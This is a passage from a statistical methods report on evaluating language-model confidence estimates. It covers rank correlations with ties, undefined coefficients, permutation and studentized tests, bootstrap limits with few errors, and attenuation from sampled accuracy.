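With 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones, c is 0.52. Averaged over all possible orderings of the confidences, the correct coefficient is zero, but the shortcut gives 0.365. An estimator with no information would therefore seem to have a moderate correlation with accuracy. If every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, the correct coefficient is 0.52 and the shortcut gives 0.64. If the three wrong answers have the three highest confidences, the correct coefficient is −0.52, but the shortcut gives 0.09, which has the wrong sign.

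When all 30 answers are right, accuracy is constant and the coefficient is undefined, but the shortcut formula returns 0.5. If the model also states the same confidence every time, all rank differences are zero and the shortcut returns a perfect 1.

Some papers print this formula even though their data have many ties. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024), for example, prints it alongside correlations between token probabilities and a stated certainty with only six levels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The printed formula is no evidence of how the coefficients were computed, because statistical packages normally apply Pearson's formula to mid-ranks and an author may have copied the textbook version into the methods section. The size of any error would also depend on how the ratings were distributed over the six levels, so the formula alone gives no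 reason to doubt the published coefficients.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* also prints the shortcut formula, but its results suggest that the coefficients were calculated correctly. One of its methods asks the model to list the parts of a translation it is unsure about, so each token has one of two values. With a two-valued variable and no association, the shortcut would return at least 0.125, and more if the model flagged few tokens. Eight of the ten coefficients between this method and token probability are below 0.125, and the lowest is 0.02. The shortcut could have produced these eight only if the two measures tended to be negatively related, so it is much more likely that the software handled ties properly.

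*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) shows how to describe the method in two sentences. It gives the shortcut formula, notes that the formula is exact only without ties, and specifies Pearson's correlation of the average ranks when there are ties.

The same paper treats ties differently for another ranking score, using a sorting function that gives tied items distinct places, for instance when five values in one model's profile are all 6.00. Using this method for a correlation would be misleading. If a researcher sorted the questions by confidence and then ranked accuracy with such a function, tied accuracies could be ranked in the same order as the confidences. A model with 100% accuracy on every question could then get a coefficient of 1.

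### Kendall's tau-b and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma

Kendall's coefficients compare questions two at a time. A pair is concordant if the question with the higher confidence also has the higher accuracy, and discordant if it has the lower accuracy. A pair that ties on either variable is neither. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, two common coefficients are

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{P_x P_y}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

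where P<sub>x</sub> is the number of pairs with different confidences and P<sub>y</sub> the number with different accuracies. Tau-b keeps tied pairs in the denominator unless they tie on both variables. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a common measure in research on human confidence, drops every tied pair.

Thirty questions make 435 pairs. In the 29-of-30 example, 406 of them have two right answers, so gamma uses only the 29 pairs that contain the wrong answer. All 29 are concordant, so gamma is 1. Tau-b is 29/√(435 × 29), or 0.26.

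Gamma discards ties in accuracy, which the estimator doesn't cause, and this makes it seem the better choice so far. But it also discards ties in confidence, which the estimator does cause. Suppose a model gets 20 answers right and 10 wrong. It states a confidence of 1.00 for one right answer, 0.50 for one wrong answer, and 0.90 for the other 28.

| Example | Pearson | Spearman | Tau-b | Gamma | AUROC |
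|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 right, wrong answer at 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1 | 1 |
| 29 right, wrong answer at 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 right, 28 answers at 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.57 |

This estimator gives 28 of the 30 answers the same confidence, yet its gamma is still 1. Of the 200 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 171 tie in confidence. Gamma leaves these ties out, while AUROC counts each as half a correctly ordered pair and comes to 0.57.

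Pohle and colleagues nevertheless prefer gamma to tau-b because they think a measure of dependence should reach 1 when the dependence is as strong as the data allow, and gamma does so for any pattern of ties. In their simulations, gamma was also slightly better at detecting associations between variables with few distinct values. Deutsch and colleagues object that gamma gives a metric no credit for matching ties in the human scores. They compare two metrics on six translations, four of which have equal human scores. The first metric gives those four the same score but puts the other two in the wrong order. The second gives all six different scores, in an order that never contradicts the human one. Gamma is 0.78 for the first metric and 1 for the second, the same value a perfect metric would get.

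Deutsch and colleagues propose counting the share of pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly predicts as tied. In their example this gives 0.93 and 0.60, which reverses the ranking given by gamma. The measure suits translation scores, where two flawless translations are equally good. It suits confidence less well, because two questions that a model solves in ten attempts out of ten may still have different chances of success, so an estimator that gives them different confidences isn't necessarily wrong. With 24 of 30 questions at 100%, an estimator with untied confidences could get at most 37% of the pairs right by this rule. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that their measure disadvantages metrics that rarely produce ties, and they add a procedure that treats scores as tied when they are close enough.

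For confidence, it makes more sense to ignore ties in accuracy but count ties in confidence against the estimator. One of the older variants that Deutsch and colleagues list does this by dividing C − D by the number of pairs with different human scores, including pairs with tied metric scores. With correctness labels in place of human scores, this variant equals 2A − 1, where A is the AUROC, so it adds no information beyond the AUROC.

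These coefficients are not on a common scale, so a gamma in one paper is not comparable with a tau-b in another. Pohle and colleagues computed several of them from counts of two plant species in 100 plots of Trinidad rainforest, many of which had equal counts. Tau-b was 0.20, Spearman's coefficient with mid-ranks was 0.22 and gamma was 0.30. The p-values from the tests of independence were all between 0.025 and 0.036, so the evidence of an association was almost the same for all three.

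### Round numbers in stated confidence

Stated confidences tie because models tend to give round numbers. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, two models could give any number between 0 and 1 as their confidence in each word or token, but every answer was a multiple of 0.1. When the model Aya23 rated single tokens, 99% of its answers were multiples of 0.2 and 54% were 0 or 1. Deutsch and colleagues found that GPT-4's quality scores tied in 70% of pairs of English-to-German translations, while the scores of COMET-22, a model trained to output a decimal number, tied in 1.3%.

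Ties in confidence reduce the spread of the confidence ranks, which appears in the denominator of Spearman's coefficient, so they can raise the coefficient as well as lower it. For the earlier model with 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones, an estimator that separates right from wrong perfectly with 30 different confidences has a coefficient of 0.52. An estimator that assigns 1.0 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one has a coefficient of 1. AUROC is 1 in both cases because both estimators separate right from wrong perfectly.

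Coarse scores raise the Spearman coefficient only if the boundary between them separates right answers from wrong ones well. If seven of the right answers also get 0.5, the coefficient is 0.47 and the AUROC is 0.87. Still, the example shows that a higher Spearman coefficient does not by itself mean better discrimination when one estimator gives round numbers and another gives decimals.

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025) tested language models as graders of Russian texts. Experts and models scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on a range of criteria, so both variables had ties. Because small subsamples contained many tied ranks, the researchers computed Spearman's coefficient for each model and each type of task, but not for each criterion. Larger groups make the coefficient more stable, but its ceiling depends on how often each score occurs and hardly at all on the number of texts.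 A three-point scale doesn't in itself lower the ceiling much. If each score occurs equally often, the coefficient can still reach 0.94 when the other variable has no ties.

### When there is nothing to correlate

Correlation coefficients are undefined when accuracy or confidence is the same for every question. AUROC can still be calculated when only confidence is constant. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested two methods that compute confidence by adding up the shares of all the answers a model gave. Unless a threshold removes the rarer answers, the shares always add up to 1, so confidence is the same for every question. Both methods had an AUROC of exactly 50%, which means their confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones. But AUROC is undefined when a model makes no errors,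 because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models word pairs in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word. The models then judged where the word came from and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When the pair was still in the conversation, all six models recognized their own words with 100% accuracy, so there were no errors for confidence to predict.

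A second experiment delayed the test until the model had seen all the pairs. The researchers tried to compute gamma separately for the model's words and the user's words in each of 4,800 runs, or 9,600 values in total. About 5,190 of these (54%) could not be computed because accuracy was 0% or 100% or confidence never changed. For one version of Gemma 3 that received no feedback, gamma could not be computed for the model's own words in any run, because it misattributed all of them in 376 of 400 runs and none in the other 24.

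The results on confidence therefore describe the runs with mixed accuracy, a selected minority. Each gamma also came from only five or ten answers, so extreme values were easy to get. Ranjan and colleagues report that gamma was 4.28 higher for the user's words than for the model's, on a transformed scale that stretches values near −1 and 1. A difference that large is possible only if many gammas were at or near those limits. The direction of the effect may well be right, but its size is weak evidence of how well confidence works in a typical run.

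Leaving out undefined coefficients can also raise the average correlation of an estimator that doesn't distinguish between hard cases. Deutsch and colleagues call this the "NaN problem", after "not a number", the value that software returns for an undefined result. In the evaluation they studied, researchers computed a correlation for each source sentence across about 15 translation systems, then averaged over sentences. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bins, which made all the scores equal for many sentences whose translations were hard to tell apart. The correlations for those sentences became undefined, so the sentences dropped out of the average. The average correlation rose by a wide margin, although the scores contained less information.

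The same could happen when a paper averages correlations over many models or datasets. Counting undefined results as zero prevents this, but it penalizes an estimator that gives the same confidence to questions with the same accuracy. Readers at least need to know how many coefficients went into each average.

### Do ties invalidate the significance test?

In large samples, ties don't invalidate the usual significance test for Spearman's coefficient, provided that the coefficient is calculated as Pearson's r on mid-ranks. The test relies on the coefficient multiplied by √n having a variance of 1 when the two variables are independent. Pohle and colleagues proved that this holds with any pattern of ties. They call this version "grade correlation" and reserve "Spearman's rho" for the version whose denominator isn't adjusted for ties. Ties shrink the variance of the unadjusted version, so applying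 the usual test to it would miss real associations too often.

If we pair the accuracies with the confidences in every possible way, the correlation coefficient has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√(n − 1), with or without ties. For 30 questions, that is 0.19.

Ties therefore lower the highest possible Spearman correlation but don't change how much the correlation varies by chance. Without ties, a perfect ranking of 30 questions gives a correlation 5.4 standard deviations above zero. This falls to 3.8 when 24 questions have 100% accuracy, 2.8 when 27 do, and 1.7 when 29 do. As ties increase, an equally good estimator becomes harder to tell from a useless one, even though the test remains valid.

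Pohle and colleagues' result applies to large samples. In their simulations, which used at least 50 observations, the tests based on mid-rank Spearman rejected true null hypotheses about as often as they should. With fewer questions and heavy ties, the standard deviation is still right, but the coefficient's distribution may not be close to normal. In the 29-of-30 example, if confidence is uninformative, the single wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the 30 places in the confidence ranking. The coefficient then has 30 equally likely values between −0.31 and 0.31, which a normal distribution describes badly.

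## What can a p-value from ten or thirty questions show?

The p-value that statistical software prints beside a correlation usually comes from a t-test. The test combines the coefficient r and the number of questions n into one number:

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

The test then compares t to Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which describes how t would vary by chance if confidence and accuracy were unrelated. The comparison is exact if the two variables are independent and at least one of them is normally distributed. A coefficient of 0.5 gives p = 0.005 with 30 questions but p = 0.14 with ten. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) points out that the common packages use the same formula for Spearman's coefficient.

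Working backwards from p = 0.05 gives the smallest coefficient that counts as significant. It depends only on the number of questions. The last two columns of the table show the power of the test, which is the probability of a significant result when the true correlation is 0.3 or 0.5. ("True" here means the correlation over an unlimited supply of similar questions.)

| Questions | Smallest significant r (5%, two-sided) | Power if the true correlation is 0.3 | Power if it is 0.5 |
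|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% | 31% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 25% | 62% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 36% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 56% | 96% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% | over 99% |

### How precisely do thirty questions fix the coefficient?

A coefficient can't go above 1, so when the true correlation is high, estimates have more room to miss on the low side than on the high side. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near −1 and 1 to make the errors roughly symmetrical:

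$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If confidence and accuracy are jointly normal, Fisher's z = artanh(r) has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. For r = 0.5 and 30 questions, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.192. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.172 to 0.927, which converts back to correlations from 0.17 to 0.73.

So a result with p = 0.005 leaves open whether the estimator is nearly useless or very good. With ten questions, the interval for a correlation of 0.5 runs from −0.19 to 0.86. Estimating that correlation to within 0.1 either way would take about 220 questions.

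A common adjustment for Spearman's coefficient multiplies the standard error by √1.06. With this adjustment, a Spearman coefficient of 0.5 on 30 questions has a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.73, practically the same as for a Pearson coefficient of 0.5.

The same standard error also gives the test's power. With 30 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 corresponds to z = 0.310, which is 1.61 standard errors above zero. The estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero to be significant, which happens about 36% of the time. For 80% power, the true value must be 2.80 standard errors above zero, so √(n − 3) must equal 2.80/0.310, which requires about 85 questions.

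### Significant estimates are too large

With 30 questions, a positive correlation estimate must be at least 0.36 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, every significant positive estimate is therefore too high. These estimates average about 0.47, roughly one and a half times the true value. With ten questions, a significant positive estimate must be at least 0.63, more than twice the true value.

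The exaggeration comes from the selection, so it does no harm if researchers publish every coefficient they compute. It does harm when a coefficient gets into the abstract because it was significant, or when a team tries several estimators and writes up the one that worked. (The number of tests a team runs is a further problem, which the section on choices fixed in advance takes up.)

A just-significant result is also a poor guide to what a repeat would find. Suppose 30 questions give r = 0.36, with p = 0.05, and the true correlation is exactly 0.36. A second set of 30 questions would then give a significant result only about half the time.

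Low power also makes a significant result weaker evidence that any correlation exists. Suppose half of the estimators people try are useless, with a true correlation of zero, and the other half have a true correlation of 0.3. However many questions there are, 2.5% of the useless ones will show a significant positive correlation by chance. With 30 questions, 36% of the useful ones will be significant, so about one significant positive result in 15 is false. With ten questions, only 13% of the useful ones will be significant, so about one in six is false. The half-and-half split is invented, but the proportion of false results rises as power falls under any split.

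### A non-significant result does not show absence

A correlation of r = 0.20 on 30 questions gives p = 0.29, which does not show that the model's confidence fails to track its accuracy. The 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.52, so the data are about as compatible with a correlation of 0.4 as with none. Even when the true correlation is 0.5, which most people would call useful, the test fails to reach significance nearly one time in five with 30 questions and more than two times in three with ten.

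Showing that a correlation is negligible requires a confidence interval that excludes every correlation large enough to matter. If anything beyond 0.1 in either direction would matter, even an observed correlation of exactly zero would be conclusive only with about 385 questions or more. With 30 questions, researchers can at best rule out strong correlations, because an observed zero excludes only those beyond 0.36 in either direction.

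Similarly, when one model's coefficient is significant and another's isn't, you need to test the difference between them before concluding that they differ. A later section gives such a test.

### When the t-test goes wrong

All these figures assume roughly normal data, but accuracy on a contest set is often far from normal. In the example with 24 of 30 questions at 100%, if the other six have accuracies of 40%, 50% and so on up to 90%, the skewness is about −2.2. Skewness measures asymmetry and is zero for a normal distribution. Stated confidence tends to be skewed in the same direction as accuracy.

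Fisher's interval is unreliable when both variables are skewed or heavy-tailed. Simulations compared eleven ways of computing a 95% interval across 920 combinations of distribution, sample size (10 to 160) and true correlation (0 or 0.5). In the worst case, Fisher's interval contained the true value only 68% of the time. Coverage became poor when both variables had a sample skewness above 1 or below -1, or when both had clearly heavier tails than a normal distribution. When the true correlation was 0.5, coverage got worse as the sample grew, because the standard error in Fisher's formula is wrong for such data. The adjusted Spearman interval's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout, but the simulations used continuous data, so they are weak evidence of how it performs on variables with many ties.

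*Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (Bishara and Hittner, 2012) uses two simulation studies to compare twelve significance tests, including t-tests for Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients, tests on transformed data, permutation tests and bootstrap tests. With 20 or more observations, converting each variable to a normal shape and then testing Pearson's r produced the fewest false alarms and missed correlations. With ten or fewer observations and extremely non-normal data, the permutation test often did better than all the others, including the bootstrap tests.

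The conversion that worked best replaces each value by its rank, subtracts a half, divides by n, and finds the point on the normal curve with that share of the distribution below it. It needs data with few ties. In the example with 24 of 30 questions at 100%, all 24 become 0.25 while the other six are spread between −2.13 and −0.90, so the result is about as lopsided as before. For saturated accuracy, the permutation test is the better choice at both ten and 30 questions.

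### The permutation test

A permutation test calculates p without using a theoretical curve. It works like the count for the five-question example at the start of this report. The test shuffles the accuracies among the questions, and p is the share of arrangements whose coefficient is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

In that example p was 0.083. The t-test gives 0.037 for the same Spearman coefficient of 0.90 and would have declared it significant.

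The t-test and the permutation test differ more on Set B. Its Pearson coefficient of 0.87 depended on a single question with very low confidence and an accuracy of zero, and the t-test gave p ≈ 0.001. When we shuffle the accuracies, the zero returns to that question in one arrangement out of ten. The coefficient is then high however the other nine accuracies are arranged, and it is at least 0.87 in about half of these cases. No other arrangement comes close. The permutation test therefore gives a p-value just over 0.05, which is about fifty times the t-test's value and fairly reflects how much one unusual question can show.

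Ten questions with no ties have 3,628,800 arrangements, and a computer can check them all. Thirty questions have about 2.7 × 10³², which is too many to check, so programs draw a few thousand shuffles at random. MRC CBU's *Permutation test in R for a bivariate Pearson correlation*, a page of advice from a Cambridge research unit, notes that such a test is no longer strictly exact. The loss is small, since with 10,000 shuffles a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.002. Analysts usually count the observed arrangement as one of the shuffles so that p can't be zero.

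A permutation test works with any coefficient, so researchers can choose Pearson's, Spearman's or AUROC based on what it measures and then get a p-value by shuffling.

### How small can the p-value get?

For the earlier model with 29 right answers out of 30, the right answers have confidences from 0.90 to 0.99 and the wrong answer has 0.10, so Pearson's coefficient is 0.99. The t-test gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰.

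That number is not credible for evidence that rests on one error. Shuffling the labels only moves the single 0 from one answer to another, so there are only 30 distinct arrangements, however many shuffles the computer makes. Only one of them gives a coefficient as far from zero as 0.99, so p is 1/30, or 0.033. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of such tests, describes the same shortage of distinct arrangements in comparisons where one of the two groups has a single member.

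If the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.89, Pearson's coefficient drops to 0.35 and the t-test's p-value rises to 0.06. The permutation p-value remains 0.033 because the wrong answer still has the lowest confidence of the thirty, and the chance of that doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

For Spearman's coefficient, the two-sided p-value is 0.067. Putting the 0 on the lowest confidence gives a coefficient of 0.31, and putting it on the highest gives −0.31, so two of the 30 arrangements are as extreme as the observed one. Both tests give 0.033 in the positive direction alone, so Pearson's coefficient is not more sensitive here. The two-sided values differ because the highest confidence is closer to the average than the lowest is, so the Pearson coefficient for the opposite arrangement is closer to zero than the observed value. Some programs compute a two-sided p-value by doubling the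 smaller one-sided value, which gives 0.067 for both coefficients.

The number of wrong answers therefore sets a floor under the p-value. For a perfect separation of right from wrong, with no ties in confidence, the floors for Spearman's coefficient and AUROC are these:

| Questions | Wrong answers | Distinct arrangements | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 0.044 |
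| 10 | 3 | 120 | 0.017 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 2 | 435 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 0.0005 |

With one error in ten questions, even confidence scores that perfectly separate right from wrong answers cannot reach significance at the 5% level. This also holds for Pearson's coefficient, whose p-value can't go below 1/10. With two errors in ten, only perfect separation is significant. If one right answer has lower confidence than one of the wrong ones, p doubles to 0.089. With a single error, the rank-based test needs at least 40 questions to reach 0.05. The same limits apply when the model gets only one or two questions right.

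Researchers can calculate the lowest possible p-value once they know how many answers were wrong, before looking at any confidence scores. If that value is above 0.05, running the test is pointless, because the result will be non-significant however good the estimator is.

Sampled accuracy usually avoids the problem, because even a few questions below 100% can be arranged in many ways if their accuracies differ. If 24 of 30 questions are tied at 100% and the other six all have different accuracies, there are more than 400 million arrangements.

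When many answers have the same confidence, the t-test and shuffling can also give very different p-values. In the earlier example with 20 right and 10 wrong answers, all but two had the same confidence: one right answer was higher and one wrong answer was lower. Spearman's coefficient was 0.27, and it depends only on whether those two answers are right or wrong. Shuffling the labels makes the higher one right and the lower one wrong 23% of the time, and the reverse equally often, so p is 0.46, while the t-test gives 0.14.

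In *Tetrachoric Correlation*, Long, Berry and Mielke (2009) similarly found that a coefficient for two yes-or-no variables needs the permutation test instead of Student's t when samples are small or category totals are very unequal. A model that answers 29 of 30 questions correctly meets both conditions.

### Independence and zero correlation are different hypotheses

The permutation test also has a limitation. Shuffling breaks every link between confidence and accuracy, so the test checks whether the two are independent, and two variables can have a correlation of zero and still be dependent.

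Suppose an estimator gives half of the questions a confidence of 70, and the model's accuracy on each of these is 50%. A quarter of the questions get a confidence of 50 and a quarter get 90. In each of these two groups, the model's accuracy is 0% on half of the questions and 100% on the other half. Average accuracy is 50% at every confidence level, so the true correlation is zero. But confidence and accuracy are still dependent, since accuracy is always 0% or 100% when confidence is 50 or 90.

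In such data the sample correlation swings more widely than shuffling suggests. DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, show that when the true correlation is zero, √n times Pearson's r has a large-sample variance of

$$\tau^2=\frac{E\left[(X-\mu_X)^2(Y-\mu_Y)^2\right]}{\sigma_X^2\,\sigma_Y^2}$$

where X is confidence, Y is accuracy, μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. The numerator averages the product of the two squared deviations, so it is large when extreme values come in pairs. Shuffled data always have a variance of about 1, because shuffling separates the pairs. In the example just given, τ² is 2. With many questions, a permutation test at the 5% level would then report a significant correlation about 17% of the time, although the true correlation is zero. In principle τ² can take any value from zero to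 infinity. If it is below 1, the test raises too few alarms and misses real correlations.

The error can also affect the sign of the coefficient. If τ² is large and the true correlation is slightly negative, significant positive results are nearly as common as significant negative ones. A researcher who gets a positive one may then wrongly conclude that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy.

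DiCiccio and Romano fix this by studentizing the coefficient, which means dividing r by τ, an estimate of its standard deviation computed from the data. They recompute τ and repeat the division for every shuffle. The test is still exact if the variables are independent, and its error rate approaches 5% as the sample grows if they are merely uncorrelated.

They simulated 1,000 small samples for each case, with a true correlation of zero. This table shows the share of samples that gave a false alarm at the 5% level, for normal data and for heavy-tailed data in which the two variables tended to be extreme together.

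| Test | Normal, n = 10 | Normal, n = 25 | Heavy tails, n = 10 | Heavy tails, n = 25 | Heavy tails, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 4.8% | 4.8% | 10.4% | 19.2% | 29.0% |
| Studentized permutation | 4.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| Bootstrap | 8.0% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.6% |

The ordinary test's false alarm rate rose with more data. The studentized test was much better, but at 25 observations its false alarm rate was still twice what it should be. The heavy-tailed case was extreme, chosen because its τ² is very large.

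Yu and Hutson extended the studentized permutation test to Spearman's coefficient by replacing the values with their ranks. They tested only for positive correlation, using 10,000 samples per case. In their hardest case, half of the points came from a distribution with a correlation of 0.9 and half from one with a correlation of −0.9. With ten observations, the false alarm rate was 9.2% for the ordinary permutation test, 9.4% for the t-test and 5.7% for the studentized test. With 200 observations, the first two rates were still above 9%, while the studentized test's was 4.9%. The studentized test's rate stayed near 5% in every distribution they tried, including the heavy-tailed one that had caused problems with Pearson's coefficient. The test probably works better in small samples with Spearman's coefficient than with Pearson's because ranks have no extreme values.

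With samples this small, the choice between the ordinary and studentized tests can change whether a correlation is significant at the 0.05 level. For the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 Australian farms, DiCiccio and Romano got p = 0.039 from the ordinary test and 0.167 from the studentized one. For blood pressure and obesity in 30 people drawn from a heart-disease study, the ordinary test gave 0.091 and the studentized one 0.009. The correlation in the full study of 462 people was 0.23, so DiCiccio and Romano judged the studentized test's result correct.

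That one draw makes the studentized test look better than it is. When they also drew 1,000 subsets of 30 people, the ordinary test was significant in 279 and the studentized test in 221, so both tests missed the correlation in more than seven subsets out of ten. The power calculation predicts about this miss rate for a true correlation of 0.23 with 30 observations, and no choice of test would have changed it much.

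In Yu and Hutson's example of 18 breast-cancer samples, the activity of two genes had a Spearman coefficient of 0.41. The ordinary permutation test gave p = 0.033, the t-test 0.047 and the studentized test 0.081. They argue that the studentized result is more reliable, because nearly every test gave a p-value above 0.5 when applied to all of the roughly 1,200 samples in the collection. But the 18 samples all came from one rare type of tumour, in which the two genes might be related even if they aren't elsewhere.

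The ordinary permutation test is the right one for a claim that confidence and accuracy are related in some way. *Inferences About the Skipped Correlation Coefficient* similarly notes that a rejection by the t-test is good evidence of dependence but a poor guide to the strength of the association. For the more usual claim, that accuracy rises with confidence, the studentized permutation test is safer and takes no extra work. The R package *PermCor*, by Fang, Yu and Hutson, provides it for both Pearson and Spearman coefficients. The package also has a version that needs no shuffling, but its documentation recommends that version only for samples of more than about 200.

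Yu and Hutson define p as the share of shuffles whose statistic is larger than the observed one, a definition that needs correcting for data with few errors. In the 29-of-30 example, no arrangement gives a larger value, so p would be zero. Including the shuffles that equal the observed value brings it back to 0.033. Studentizing does not change p in this example, because the studentized statistic ranks the 30 arrangements by distance from zero in the same order as the unstudentized one.

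### The bootstrap with few errors

Howell's *Randomization Test on Correlations* distinguishes permutation tests, which are for testing a hypothesis, from the bootstrap, which is for estimating a quantity. To get a bootstrap interval for a correlation, we draw 30 questions at random from the set of 30, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each question's confidence stays paired with its accuracy. We compute the coefficient, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

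With 29 right answers and one wrong, a resample leaves out the wrong answer with probability (29/30)³⁰, or 36%. All its answers are then right, so neither the correlation nor AUROC is defined. Software may stop with an error or drop these resamples without warning.

Dropping the resamples that contain no wrong answer gives a misleading result. Every remaining resample contains at least one copy of the same wrong answer, with its confidence of 0.10, so AUROC is always 1 and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient stays very close to 0.99. Bootstrapping only reuses observed errors, so it can't account for the next wrong answer, which might well have a confidence of 0.95.

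With three wrong answers out of 30, the share of resamples in which AUROC is undefined falls to 4%, but the bootstrap interval still has zero width if those three answers have the lowest confidences. The interval is of little use until there are enough errors that the confidence estimator has misranked some of them.

### Error bars on small benchmarks

Language model researchers have had a similar argument about accuracy itself. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined the usual error bar, the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 benchmarks for each value at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Then they counted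 how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

The usual error bars and bootstrap intervals were both too narrow on small benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Two other methods did well at every size: the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

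For a score of 29 out of 30, the usual formula gives an interval from 90% to 103%, while Wilson's gives 83% to 99%. If all 30 answers are right, the usual interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which would imply that the model can never make a mistake. Wilson's runs from 89% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults, impossible values and zero width, in published results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

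Their simulations cover average scores, differences and odds ratios between two models, and the F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and missed positives). They did not test correlations, so the threshold of "a few hundred datapoints" in their title does not apply to them. They also decline to name an exact number, since it depends on the case. Wilson's formula cannot give an interval for a correlation either, because it applies only to proportions. Their F1 result is the most relevant here, since F1, like a correlation, is a ratio and not a simple average, and its bootstrap intervals were again too narrow.

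## How does noise in measured accuracy distort the correlation?

If a model gets seven of ten attempts at a question right, its true success rate (the share it would get right over unlimited attempts) could easily be 60% or 80%. This sampling error usually pulls the correlation between measured accuracy and confidence towards zero, but it can push the correlation up if the confidence comes from the same ten attempts.

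### How far noise lowers the coefficient

Let p be the true success rate on a question and k the number of independent answers the researcher samples. Sampled accuracy is then p plus a random error, which averages zero and has variance p(1 − p)/k. Across questions, sampled accuracy varies partly because the success rates differ and partly because of these errors. The share that comes from real differences is its reliability:

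$$R=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p)+\overline{p(1-p)}/k}$$

The bar stands for the average over questions. If the errors in measured accuracy are unrelated to confidence, they don't change the covariance between the two on average, but they increase the standard deviation of measured accuracy, which Pearson's formula divides by. The expected correlation is therefore roughly √R times the correlation between confidence and the true success rate. Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation".

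Suppose the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, so R is k/(k + 2). Even an estimator that knows every success rate exactly can't be expected to do better than this:

| Answers per question | Reliability | Expected correlation for a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
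| 16 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Spearman's coefficient has the same limits here, because every possible number of right answers is equally likely. With one answer per question, the perfect estimator's AUROC is only 5/6, or about 0.83, because it gives the model's success rate on each question, which doesn't determine whether a particular attempt succeeds.

The number of answers needed per question depends on how much the success rates differ between questions. If they all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the perfect estimator's correlation with measured accuracy is only 0.31 with eight answers per question and 0.68 with 64. If the model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, one answer per question is enough.

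Confidence can also be noisy: a model may state 70 the first time and 90 the next. This noise also lowers the correlation, but it is a real weakness of the confidence estimate because a user who asks once gets the noisy number, whereas the noise in sampled accuracy comes from the researcher's measurement.

Repeating a question under one prompt doesn't remove the effect of the prompt itself. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models, varying the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. Rerunning any one prompt would have produced identical answers, but question difficulty measured with a single combination of wording and order had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model.

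### More questions or more answers?

Suppose a researcher can collect at most 240 answers, the success rates are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the estimator's correlation with them is 0.5. The table shows the approximate power of the usual test at the 5% level.

| Questions | Answers per question | Expected correlation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 0.29 | over 99% |
| 120 | 2 | 0.35 | 98% |
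| 60 | 4 | 0.41 | 91% |
| 30 | 8 | 0.45 | 71% |
| 15 | 16 | 0.47 | 43% |

For a fixed total number of answers, asking new questions makes an association easier to detect than repeating the same ones, even though it leaves the coefficient smaller. With N answers in total and k per question, the expected coefficient is about r√(N/(k + 2)) standard errors above zero, where r is the correlation with the true success rate. This value falls as k rises.

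A contest set with 30 questions can't be extended, but collecting more answers per question raises the test's power. Power is 34% with one answer per question, 71% with eight and 80% with 64. It can't rise above 81%, the power for 30 questions with perfectly measured accuracy.

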